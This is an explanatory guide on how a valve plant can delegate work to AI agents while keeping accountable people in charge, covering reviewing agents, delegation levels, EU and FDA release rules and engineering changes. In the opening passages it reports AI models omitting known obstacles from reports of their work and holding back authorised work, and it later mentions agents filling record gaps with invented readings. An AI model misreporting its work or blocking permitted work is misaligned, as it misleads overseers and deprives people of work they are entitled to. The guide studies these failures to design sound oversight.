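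Omissions like this are a known weakness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A checker who reads only the agent's summary can't catch a problem it leaves out, so the checker will make almost all the same errors as the agent on those items. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) proposes that automated evaluators judge the records in external systems instead of the agent's account of what it did. This remedy suits people equally well. For the rush order, the relevant records are the drawing, the bench's calibration record and the other customer's order for 40 valves. An approver who has looked at none of these has not given independent approval, whatever their job title.

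### Agents that review other agents

A plant short of reviewers may want a second agent to check the first. The simplest choice is another copy of the same model, which can help. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write and review programs for 116 tasks, without letting the reviewer run the code. The share of correct programs rose from 71.6% to 84.5% when Codex GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, but stayed at 91.4% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its own.

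A copy of the agent has the same training, tends to have the same gaps, and in a plant will often read the same data. Its review is therefore part of preparing the proposal, like a writer rereading a draft, and does not count as approval by a second party.

Using a different model can help more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from the difference between models. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original.

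A different reviewer can also do harm. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Claude's review raised Codex's drafts from 71.6% to 89.7% correct, while Codex's review lowered Claude's from 91.4% to 82.8%. The reviewers rewrote the programs, so a poor review could replace working code with broken code. A reviewer that can only pass or refuse work would do harm by holding up sound work, which in a factory means late orders. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a study in which models that misjudged an action held back authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

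The planted errors in these experiments were in the text or code the reviewer was given. An error in a production plan may depend on a fact that isn't recorded in any of the plant's systems, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of such errors.

Within those limits, a reviewing agent can be very useful because it can compare every proposal, however tedious, with all five systems at any hour. For the rush order, it could report that the seal does not match the drawing, that the bench's calibration is overdue and that 40 valves for another customer will be late. It will do this better if the quality manager, rather than sales, sets its instructions, if it runs on a capable model from another developer, and if it reads the systems of record directly without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Its objections should go to the approver with links to the records, and the plant can let a serious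 objection block the plan automatically.

Nothing that needs independent approval should be released just because the reviewing agent passed it. Like any software, the agent cannot verify that anybody pressurised the valves, and it cannot be held accountable to the customer if they leak. Even if it finds nothing wrong with the EPDM seals, the design engineer still has to find out what the customer pumps through the valves and then decide whether to approve.

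## How to decide which actions need an accountable person

Suppose the valve plant's agent proposes 300 actions a day, from reordering gaskets to substituting a seal, and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 25 hours, so the plant has to choose which actions need a person's decision and which the agent can take itself.

### Responsibility, authority and accountability

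Responsibility for a task means having the job of doing it. Authority is the right to make decisions that other people act on. Accountability means having to answer for the result, which includes explaining it, putting it right and bearing the consequences. When the plant runs short of gaskets, a storekeeper is responsible for ordering more and the purchasing manager has the authority to spend the money. The manager is also accountable to the plant director if the gaskets turn out to be useless.

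A company can give the storekeeper's task to software, because a correct order is equally good whoever places it. It can also give software some authority, for example by having the ERP treat an agent's small orders as final. But it cannot give software accountability, because an agent has nothing to lose. When a manager delegates to an employee, the manager still answers to the director, and the employee answers to the manager. If the manager delegates to an agent instead, the manager keeps all the accountability. The company answers to the customer in both cases, though a contract with the software's supplier may let it recover some of its losses.

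*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* takes a similar view of physical safety. It states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", where "responsible" means roughly what "accountable" means here. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued this voluntary guidance in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries. It is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, who want to use AI with operational technology, the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

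Accountability does little good without authority. If the quality manager's name goes on every certificate but the agent releases the lots, the customer can blame the manager for a bad lot the manager had no chance to stop.

### Six questions about an action

The plant can sort actions by asking what would happen if the agent got one wrong:

1. Does a law or contract name a human decider? A customer's contract may require the quality manager to sign each test certificate. An agent can fill in the certificate, but the plant breaks the contract if the manager does not make the decision.
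2. Can the plant undo the action, and at what cost? A planner can reverse a change to the job sequence with one click until an operator starts work. After that, the cost includes set-up time and any metal the operator has cut.
3. Would somebody notice an error before it did harm? The storekeeper will notice the wrong gaskets on opening the box. If the test bench has the wrong pass limit, bad valves will simply appear to pass.
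4. Do outsiders rely on it? The plant can change a delivery date in the ERP, but it can't give the customer back the fitter who was booked for Friday.
5. Does it trade one function's goal against another's? Cheaper cutting tools help the purchasing budget and may stop production's machines more often.
6. Can it injure someone? A faster conveyor can hurt the operator beside it, and weak bolts can hurt somebody in another country.

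The answers should describe the worst error that is reasonably likely, since almost any action looks harmless if it goes to plan.

These questions apply to each kind of action, not to the agent as a whole. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, an article sponsored by the software company HighByte, describes a HighByte agent that configures data pipelines and has one setting for all its work: manual, AI-assisted or autonomous. In the assisted mode, the one in production use, the agent proposes about 80% of the configuration work and an operator accepts or rejects each change. HighByte's technology chief said of the autonomous mode, "I don't think we're totally ready for it." A single setting may suit an agent with one job, but the valve plant's agent both reorders gaskets and drafts design changes.

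### Four levels of delegation

The answers place each action at one of four levels:

1. Act alone. The agent acts and records what it did. This suits actions for which all six answers are harmless, such as attaching a photo to a defect report or reminding a technician that a calibration is due.
2. Act within a standing limit. An accountable person sets a boundary in advance, and the agent must ask before going beyond it. This suits actions that are harmless only up to a certain size or under certain conditions.
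3. Propose for one approval. The person with authority over the action decides, even if that person gave the agent the job. This is the minimum when a law or contract names a decider, when outsiders rely on the action, or when an error would be expensive to undo but easy to spot.
4. Propose for independent approval. This is necessary when an error could injure someone, or when it would be both expensive to undo and hard to notice before it did harm.

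If the answers point to different levels, the strictest level applies. A trade-off between two functions' goals needs an approver who is accountable for both. If the only available approver stands to gain from favouring one side, the plant should require independent approval. These rules reflect a judgement about likely costs, and a plant with different products might reasonably set the levels differently.

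*AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor* (Panchal, 2026) proposes a similar split for machine shops. Agents would draft quotes, suggest schedule changes, fill in quality paperwork and flag trends. People would approve prices, customer commitments and production priorities, and qualified staff would decide whether to accept parts and what to do with defective ones. The trade magazine American Machinist published the piece in November 2026 as a contributed article linked to Groovy Web, a software developer, so its author has a commercial interest in shops adopting agents. That interest could also explain why the article leaves these decisions to people, because buyers may accept an agent more readily if a person stays in charge.

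Panchal requires "a person" to approve prices, so a shop owner could approve a quote that they had asked the agent to draft. One such approval is probably enough for a routine job, but it would not be enough for an action that could injure someone.

### Testing the levels on four everyday actions

| Action | What decides the level | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Place a suspect lot on hold | Quality staff can lift the hold in minutes, and somebody will ask about a late lot | Act alone |
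| Reorder spare parts | The cost of an error grows with the size of the order | Act within a standing limit |
| Change a machine setting | Engineers have tested some values and not others | Standing limit inside the tested range, independent approval outside it |
| Close a defect report | People stop looking for the problem | One approval for a cosmetic defect, independent approval for one that affects how the valve works |

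For spare parts, the limit should cover only the same part number from a supplier the plant already uses. If the agent proposes a cheaper "equivalent", that is a different part, and someone has to judge whether it will work.

Machine settings are harder to decide about. Suppose engineers have tested the tool that tightens the valves' bolts at torques from 38 to 42 newton-metres, and the valves stayed sealed throughout. The agent can adjust the tool within that range on its own. At 34, a valve might pass its pressure test but leak six months later, which could injure somebody.

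Sight Machine (2026), which sells agents for this kind of work, says that its agents start by recommending settings and that manufacturers can later let them control particular settings directly. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 1%, a manufacturer would first need to see about 300 recommendations in a row without an error. Even this assumes that somebody would have noticed any errors and that plant conditions stay the same.

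Someone other than the person who made the fix should approve closing a defect report, even though this looks like the most harmless of the four actions. Anyone with access can reopen the report, but nobody has a reason to, and if the fix did not work, the plant may keep building faulty valves until a customer complains. The agent could still close exact duplicates under a standing limit, as long as the original report stays open.

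### Why stopping is usually safer to delegate than releasing

A plant can let an agent place holds while a person keeps the authority to lift them, because a wrong hold is easier to catch than a wrong release. If the agent holds a good lot by mistake, the valves stay in the warehouse until a planner asks where they are and the quality manager lifts the hold. A bad lot released by mistake leaves the plant, and nobody questions it because the records look normal. The agent should not lift even its own holds, since lifting a hold can amount to releasing the lot.

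False holds still cause problems. CISA warns that false alarms can cause downtime, distract operators and lead to further mistakes, and it advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with the base rate of real faults. Suppose 1% of lots are faulty, and the agent holds 95% of the faulty lots and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 lots, it will hold on average 9.5 faulty ones and 49.5 sound ones, so only 16% of its holds are justified. Quality staff who lift five needless holds for every real one may start lifting them without checking the lots. A plant with this problem could cap the number of lots the agent may hold at once, so that it can act alone only within a standing limit.

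Some false stops are dangerous. Switching off the fan that clears solvent fumes from a paint booth creates a hazard, as does stopping the coolant pump on a hot furnace. A needless hold can also hurt people outside the plant, for example if a waterworks needs the held valves for an urgent repair. Postponing maintenance leaves the machine running, so it does not count as a stop. Before delegating a stop, the plant needs to know which state is safe and whether the stop leads there.

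Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires a way to bring high-risk AI systems to "a halt in a safe state". CISA similarly recommends failsafe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control.

An agent's ability to stop a machine should add to the machine's ordinary safety circuits and never replace them. CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Operators who rely on the agent to raise the alarm may assume that no alarm means the machine is safe.

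### Standing limits

A person who sets a standing limit approves a rule instead of each action. For example, a purchasing manager who lets an agent reorder gaskets up to a certain value will not see most of the orders, but has decided in advance that they are acceptable. If an order within the limit goes wrong, the manager is accountable for having set the rule that allowed it.

For losses that the plant can put a price on, arithmetic gives a starting point for the limit. Let p be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, s the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer would catch, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of one review, including delay. A review pays for itself when

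p × s × L > c

With illustrative values of 2% for p, 90% for s and $15 for c, reviews are worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $830. If the reviewer catches only 48% of the errors, as in the earlier example of correlated mistakes, the threshold rises to about $1,560. The higher threshold is a reason to find a better reviewer before raising the limit. The formula doesn't apply to injuries, because a plant should not weigh them against review time.

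A limit on each action can still allow a large change in small steps. If an agent may raise the bolt-tightening torque by up to 2% at a time, ten permitted increases can take it from 40 to almost 49 newton-metres, far above the 42 that engineers tested. The plant can prevent this by measuring every change from the original setting instead of the latest one. Spending also needs a limit on the running total, because 25 orders of $800 come to $20,000. That limit should cover the whole plant, or three agents could each spend the full amount.

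Steps of different kinds can also add up. In the rush order, standing limits for delivery dates, job sequence and maintenance dates would let the agent carry out three of the plan's five steps without asking anyone. One remedy is to make the agent propose the complete plan whenever it would use two or more limits for the same order.

The plant should judge a limit by the largest total it permits, because whoever approves the limit approves everything within it. The sales coordinator should not set the agent's limit on delivery promises. Each limit needs a named owner and an expiry date, and it should lapse if the product, the machine or the agent's model changes. CISA warns that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate. Where AI updates control logic, CISA's guidance recommends that a person step in at points defined by safety thresholds, readings from other sensors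 or changes of state.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but those rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including some in employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. It also reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, so a plant that wants to prepare early has little official detail to follow.

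Under the Act's oversight rule, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. This is weaker than independent approval because an agent could act first and leave a person to reverse the action later, which doesn't help once a batch has shipped. The rule requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance.

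Whether factory AI is high-risk often depends on whether it is a safety component. The 2026 amendment defines this as a part of a product or AI system that serves to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. AI used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition therefore covers a vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near, but not an agent that reduces heating costs. It probably does not cover an agent that proposes the release of valves, because the agent is not part of the valve. The plant should still require independent approval for the release, since a defective valve can injure someone.

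The technical requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine will instead come through the EU's Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and that the Commission must add the AI requirements by 2 August 2028.

A valve plant's AI agents may be more likely to fall under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules when they assign jobs than when they approve valves for release. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes allocating tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count punctuality, reliability and performance ratings among these, but not availability or a required qualification such as a forklift permit. An agent that assigns pressure tests to any certified technician on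 shift would be outside the category, but one that assigns urgent tests to the technicians with the best error records would be inside it, even if the plant's only aim was better testing.

Having a supervisor approve the roster would not by itself change that. Under the draft, human involvement matters only as evidence that the AI's task is narrow or preparatory and therefore exempt, and the exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. The European Commission would also assess linked agents as one system, so a plant could not avoid the rules by having one agent score the technicians and another assign the jobs.

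## Quality release

The last step in the rush-order plan is to release the 60 valves once they pass their pressure test. This step needs independent approval because a leaking valve can injure someone, but an agent can do much of the work before the release.

### From finished lot to released lot

Most releases have the same five steps, although a plant may combine some of them.

| Step | What an agent can prepare | What a person decides |
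|---|---|---|
| Check that the records are complete | A list of missing entries, signatures and batch numbers | Whether other evidence can fill a gap or the team must repeat the work |
| Check that test results meet the specification | A comparison of each reading with its limit | Whether a valve that failed may have another test |
| Investigate deviations | The relevant data, similar past cases and a draft explanation | Whether the evidence supports the explanation, and which other lots have the same problem |
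| Choose the disposition | A recommendation with links to the records | Whether to release, hold, rework, accept as is or scrap |
| Change the lot's status | A message to the warehouse | Nothing new, because the QMS changes the status when the authorised person signs |

The first step suits an agent because it is long and dull. If each of the 60 valves has 12 entries in its history (an illustrative figure), somebody has to check 720 entries. An agent can do that in minutes. It should report gaps and never fill them. If it fills a gap with a plausible invented reading, the lot gets through when the empty field would have stopped it.

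Ordinary software can compare readings with limits, and it gives the same answer every time. Deciding what to do after a failure is harder. If a valve with a slight leak has a 30% chance of passing any one test, and production may test it up to three times, it has a 66% chance of passing at least once. An agent working towards a deadline may propose a retest after each failure, and each proposal will look reasonable. The quality manager should therefore set the rule for retests in advance, and the QMS should keep the result of every attempt.

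A deviation is a departure from the approved instructions or an unexpected result. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, an article in Pharmaceutical Online by compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a European medicine maker that used an AI tool to read incident descriptions and propose how serious each deviation was. The company's quality team approved every rating. Months later, a periodic review compared the ratings by site and found that one site's deviations had all been rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the model scored incidents low when their descriptions lacked words such as "sterile". Some of those incidents should have been rated high.

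This is one consultant's account and includes no error rates, but it suggests a weakness in approving items one at a time. Each rating had looked plausible to the person who approved it. A plant that lets an agent draft its investigations should also have someone compare a few months of results by site, product and shift.

The fourth step is the release decision. The fifth, changing the lot's status, is clerical, but the warehouse acts on that status. If the agent's login can change it, the agent can release the lot even if the written procedure reserves that decision for the quality manager.

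### Who must make the decision

The law on release is strictest for medicines. In the United States, section 211.22 of the federal rule *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (eCFR, 1978) requires every drug factory to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject its products. Under section 211.192, the unit must review and approve all of a batch's production and control records before the firm releases the batch. The firm must also investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if it has already shipped the batch, and extend the investigation to other batches that may have the same problem.

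The rule requires the firm to reject a drug that misses its specifications. The firm may reprocess the drug with the quality unit's approval, but the reprocessed drug must then meet the specifications.

In its 2006 guidance on quality systems, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says the manufacturing and quality units should normally remain independent of each other, although Section 211.22 itself does not use the word "independent". The FDA accepts that one person may do both jobs in very limited circumstances, but recommends that another qualified person, with no part in production, periodically review that person's quality work.

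For human medicines in the EU, a named individual, the Qualified Person (QP), decides whether to release a batch. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) divides a release into three stages: staff check how the factory made and tested the batch, a QP certifies it (the quality release), and the site moves it to saleable stock. Until certification, the batch must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site, with physical or electronic safeguards against early release.

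Annex 16 requires the QP to ensure personally that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the release complies with any additional national requirements, and that the certification is recorded in the register. The QP is also responsible for a further 21 points, but trained staff or third parties may do the work. These points include checking that the records are complete, that the test data meet the specification and that investigations are sufficiently complete. The QP may rely on this work only with continuing assurance that the reliance is well founded.

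An agent could gather the evidence for most of those 21 points. But Annex 16 mentions only personnel and third parties as delegates, so the safer reading is that a person still has to complete each task. The QP may also certify a batch despite an unexpected departure from the approved process, if the batch meets its registered specifications and an investigation finds that the effect is negligible.

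The EU's directive on good manufacturing practice puts quality control under a qualified person who is independent of production. Annex 16 has no clause on this independence. Veterinary medicines have had their own binding rules since 16 July 2026, and according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*, these also include QP certification.

The rules for medical devices are less strict. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the international quality standard for device makers. Its clause on release, *8.2.6 Monitoring and measurement of product*, forbids release until the manufacturer has completed its planned checks, and requires a record of who authorised it. For products that fail a requirement, ISO (2016) requires the manufacturer to document who has the authority to decide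 what happens to them, and to record the reasons for each decision. Another clause requires top management to ensure that people who verify work have the independence they need, but it does not bar a production manager from authorising a release.

Most other factories, including the valve plant, follow ISO 9001, the general quality standard, usually because their customers ask for it. Clause 8.6 of the 2015 edition forbids release before the planned checks are complete, unless a relevant authority and, where applicable, the customer approve an exception. Any authorised person may authorise the release, but the manufacturer must be able to trace who did so and must keep evidence that the product conforms.

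The aerospace version, AS9100D, adds that a manufacturer may use a nonconforming part as it is, or repair it, only with approval from the organisation responsible for the design or its authorised delegate. The customer must also agree if the part departs from the contract. ISO planned a new edition of ISO 9001 for autumn 2026, and the aerospace industry planned to replace AS9100 soon afterwards, so a plant should check which edition its contracts name.

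| Product | Who authorises release | Independence from production |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs | The quality control unit | FDA normally expects it, though section 211.22 does not use the word |
| EU human medicines | A Qualified Person | Required of the head of quality control, not stated for the QP in Annex 16 |
| US medical devices | A person whose identity is on record | Only as far as the work needs it |
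| General manufacture | A traceable person | Not required |
| Aerospace | A traceable person, with design approval for using or repairing faulty parts | Not required for release |

The valve plant could therefore meet ISO 9001 by having the production manager sign every lot. The plant requires the quality manager's approval because of the risk of injury and because the production manager has an interest in the month's output.

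### Unreviewed documents at Purolea

In October 2025, FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The firm said it used AI agents to help comply with FDA's rules. According to FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the agents had written drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out the ingredients and instructions for making each product. The firm had not checked that these documents were accurate and lawful. FDA cited this as a violation of section 211.22(c), which requires the quality unit to approve or reject procedures and specifications.

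Purolea had also distributed drugs without process validation, which is gathering evidence that a process reliably makes a good product. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm said it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

A reviewer could have carefully read every procedure the agents wrote, found each one sensible, and still not noticed that a procedure for validation was missing. To catch the omission, the reviewer needed to know what the law required before starting.

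In the letter, FDA cited the failures in batch release separately, under section 211.22(a) and the rules on testing. The quality unit had not ensured that anybody reviewed batch records before release, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. The investigators also found insects and filth in the building. FDA did not describe an agent releasing a bad batch or attribute any of these problems to AI, and a firm in this condition might have broken the same rules with procedures written by people.

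Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (May 2026) quotes Michael Davis, acting director of FDA's drug centre, who similarly said that an expert from the quality unit must clear an agent's output before anyone acts on it.

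It is still unclear how thorough the review must be. National Law Review raises the question of whether a firm may review less as a tool proves more reliable, and notes that quality staff have little reason to try this while they can be held responsible for violations. Taken literally, "any output" would include a reminder that a calibration is due. FDA's requirement also does not ensure independent approval, because the same quality manager could ask an agent to draft a specification and then approve it. The federal rule for master production records is stricter because it requires one person to prepare and sign the record and a second to check it independently.

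### Europe's draft rule on AI in medicine factories

European regulators have proposed to keep language models out of the most important uses altogether. Their draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guidelines for medicine factories. (PIC/S is a cooperation scheme among medicines inspectorates, which consulted on the draft with the European Commission.)

Under the draft, a use is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Factories could use a trained model for critical work only if it does not keep learning in use (static) and always gives the same output for the same input (deterministic). Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP [good manufacturing practice] applications". Using an agent to recommend whether to release a batch would almost certainly count as critical. In non-critical uses,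 qualified staff would be responsible for ensuring that a language model's output suits its purpose.

The draft would also affect an agent that retrains an inspection model and puts it back into production, as NVIDIA says its factory manager can. The factory would have to document every change to the model and assess whether the model needs retesting. It would also have to separate duties, so staff who have seen the test data should not train the same model. If a small team cannot avoid this, those staff may train the model only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data.

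The rule on human review applies when a factory has tested a model less thoroughly because a person uses its output to make the decision. The factory must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual job, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on how critical the process is, a person may have to check every output. Bhandari writes that most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. Another clause requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory has to measure how well its current staff perform. This measurement is useful because human checkers are often less accurate than managers assume.

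The ban on language models may not last. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). At a conference in April, an EMA official said that many respondents opposed prohibiting specific technologies and preferred risk-based rules, Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations*.

EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The programme in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* included questions about whether guardrails can reliably catch invented data, how much human oversight a factory would still need with them, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two would be enough. Release is an obvious candidate for such a decision. Drapeau (2026), in *The Ban May Not Survive. It Does Not Matter*, points out that language models also struggle to meet the draft's other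 requirements, because nobody outside the developer knows what data the models learned from and their explanations may not reflect how they reached an answer.

In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described it as a work in progress. Even if the final version allows language models in critical uses, a QP will still have to certify each batch, because that duty comes from separate legislation.

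### Releases that already rely on machines

Medicine makers have automated parts of this process for decades, and three existing provisions seem to show that a release can happen without some of the people usually involved.

Section 211.68(c) of the US drug rule covers operations such as weighing ingredients, adding them to a batch, calculating the yield and cleaning equipment. Normally one person does the work and another checks it. Automated equipment may take the place of one of them, as long as a person checks that the equipment did the job properly. The firm must also routinely calibrate, inspect or check the equipment under a written programme.

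This saves labour, but the provision applies only to the sections it lists. Those sections do not cover the quality unit's authority to approve a batch, its review of the records, or the two signatures on a master production record, so an agent that drafts a master production record does not replace either person who signs it. Routine checks would also be harder to design for an agent than for a scale, because an agent may take different steps each time it does the same job.

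Real-time release testing goes further by replacing tests on the finished product. A tablet maker might measure the amount of drug in the powder and the weight of the tablets throughout production, instead of sending a sample to the laboratory at the end. EMA's *Guideline on Real Time Release Testing* (2025) explains that this can eliminate some or all of the tests in a product's specification. The manufacturer first has to show that the measurements accurately predict the quality of the finished product, and regulators have to approve the method.

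The measurements then inform the release decision, but a batch still needs certification because Annex 16 lists compliance with the real-time testing programme among the QP's responsibilities. The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018) prohibits manufacturers from switching to testing the finished product if the real-time results fail or are heading towards failure. The manufacturer must investigate and take the result into account in the release decision.

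Parametric release applies the same idea to products sterilised in their final container. The manufacturer releases the batch based on data such as the temperature, pressure and duration of sterilisation, without a sterility test on the finished product. It still has to test samples from each batch for microbes before sterilisation. Process data from the whole batch are better evidence than the usual sterility test, which uses few units and misses some microbes because they do not grow in it. If one unit in 1,000 is contaminated, a test of 20 units has only about a 2% chance of including a contaminated one.

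Annex 17 requires at least two independent systems to check the sterilisation records. These may be two people, or "a validated computer system plus a person". This is the best precedent for a reviewing agent because it explicitly allows software to do one of the two checks, close to release. But the computer compares known measurements with limits that people approved in advance, and a person still does the other check. A passed sterility test cannot make up for sterilisation data that miss the specification.

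Outside medicine, a factory can automate more. A screw maker might let its QMS release any lot whose measurements are all within limits, without anyone reviewing each lot. ISO 9001 requires the factory to be able to trace who authorised the release, and the factory could reasonably argue that this is the manager who approved the rule. Such a standing limit makes sense for a product whose failures do little harm and are easy to notice. It makes less sense for valves, because the software can check only the measurements somebody thought to include.

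### The missing bolts on a Boeing 737

Every release method described so far assumes that the records show what happened to the product. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing.

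Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that the fuselage supplier's staff could replace damaged rivets beside it. They had to take out the bolts to open it. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, which would have led to an inspection after somebody put the bolts back. Nobody made the record or inspected the bolts, and Boeing delivered the aircraft at the end of October.

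In its 2025 final report, the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight for its parts-removal process. It also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing.

A completeness check compares the records a product has with the records it should have. Because the aircraft's file had no record of the plug's removal, it listed no required inspection of the bolts, and a reviewer looking for missing signatures would not have found one missing for that inspection. More signatures at the end would have helped only if someone had looked at the plug itself.

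The NTSB's preliminary report includes a photograph that Boeing employees had shared in a text message about refitting the cabin interior. It shows the plug closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions. Boeing's records also showed the rivet repair, which required opening the plug.

An agent could help find contradictions like that. If engineers tell it which parts must come off for each repair, it can look for a removal record after the repair and place a hold if there is none. It would still miss work that left no trace in any system. For parts that can kill someone if they are missing, the manufacturer needs a physical inspection before panels or insulation cover them.

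### Releasing the 60 valves

By Friday morning the team has built all 60 valves with EPDM seals, although the design engineer has not yet decided whether to allow those seals. The agent has compiled the release file for the quality manager and reports that 58 valves passed their first pressure test, one leaked and then passed a second test, and one has no reading. The test bench's calibration expired on Thursday. The store issued 63 seals for the order, although each valve takes only one.

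The quality manager can resolve most of these problems by midday. A technician tests the valve that has no reading. The valve that leaked stays on hold until someone finds out why, because one pass after one failure doesn't show that it is sound. The technician also compares the bench's gauge with a reference gauge that is still in calibration. If the two agree, the manager can accept the readings and record the reason. If they disagree, all 60 valves need another test.

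The three extra seals may matter more than the missing reading. The assembler may have dropped them on the floor, or somebody may have opened three valves after their test and replaced the seals without recording it. In the second case, three of the passing results no longer apply to the valves in the crate. The agent can find the mismatch in the stock figures, but only the people who worked on the valves can explain it. If they don't know, the manager should have the whole lot tested again.

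These checks do not show whether the seals are the right material. The valves do not conform to the drawing, and the quality manager has no authority to change it. All 60 valves, including the 58 that passed on the first attempt, stay on hold until the design engineer decides about the seals.

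## Engineering changes

The plant can ship the 60 valves with their EPDM seals only if the design engineer approves an engineering change. The team should have waited for that approval before fitting the seals. A refusal would now mean taking the valves apart, so the design engineer is under much more pressure to agree than they were on Tuesday.

### From request to verification

A less urgent example shows the usual steps. A supplier stops making the zinc-plated bolts that hold the valve's cover in place, and a buyer proposes stainless steel bolts of the same size.

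1. Request. The buyer describes the change in the PLM and gives the reason for it.
2. Impact analysis. An engineer works out what else the change affects, such as other products, spare-part kits and assembly instructions. Engineers tested the tightening torque of 38 to 42 newton-metres with plated bolts. Stainless ones have different friction, so the plant has to test the torque again.
3. Classification. Somebody decides whether the change is major or minor, which determines who reviews it.
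4. Decision. A change board considers a major change. Its members usually come from engineering, quality, production and purchasing, and one named person answers for the decision.
5. Effective date. The board decides from which date, lot or serial number the change applies.
6. Existing stock. The board decides what to do with the old bolts, half-built valves and valves already sold. If the old bolts are merely out of production, the plant can use up what it has. If they crack, it has to scrap them and contact customers.
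7. Verification. Somebody checks that the assemblers have the new drawing and that the first valves match it and pass their tests.

In a small plant, the board may be two people, which is enough if they understand the change and neither of them requested it.

### Major and minor changes

Engineers compare an old part with a new one on form, fit and function. Form is the part's shape, size, weight and other visible features. Fit is whether it joins properly to the parts around it. Function is what it does, how well and for how long. The stainless bolt looks the same and screws into the same hole, but it may not hold the cover as well because common stainless bolts are weaker than common high-strength plated ones.

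Companies usually call a change major if it affects form, fit, function, safety or anything in the customer's contract. A minor change, such as correcting a spelling mistake on a drawing, normally gets a new revision under the same part number. If the old and new parts are not interchangeable, the new one should get its own number so that storekeepers and investigators can tell them apart.

Fewer people review a change when it is classified as minor. Suppose each of four board members would independently spot a particular fault half the time. The fault would get past all four about 6% of the time. If somebody classified the change as minor and sent it to only one of them, the fault would get through half the time. Misclassifying a minor change as major takes a little of the board's time.

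People can also fail to recognise that something is a change and needs classifying. AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Replacement in Kind* (2020), an insurer's guidance, describes recognising a change as one of the more basic problems in managing it. An agent could accurately describe the EPDM ring as "alternative seal, same dimensions", which makes the change sound minor.

The proposer should therefore not make the final decision on whether a change is minor or major. An agent can safely raise a change from minor to major by itself, but a person outside the proposer's team should confirm that a change is minor. A reviewer should also read a random sample of the minor changes. If 3% of a plant's minor changes should have been classed as major (an illustrative figure), a reviewer who reads 30 has about a 60% chance of finding at least one of them.

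### Where the duty to approve comes from

ISO 10007 is the international guidance on configuration management, the practice of tracking what a product consists of and which version is current. It recommends that, before approving a change, a person or group with authority over the design confirm that the change is necessary, its consequences are acceptable and it is categorized correctly. A plant has to follow this guidance only if a contract requires it.

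ISO 13485 is binding on many medical device makers. Its clause on design changes requires them to review, verify and approve a change before introducing it, and to validate it where appropriate. The review must cover products in production and those already delivered. The clause does not require the approver to be a different person from the designer.

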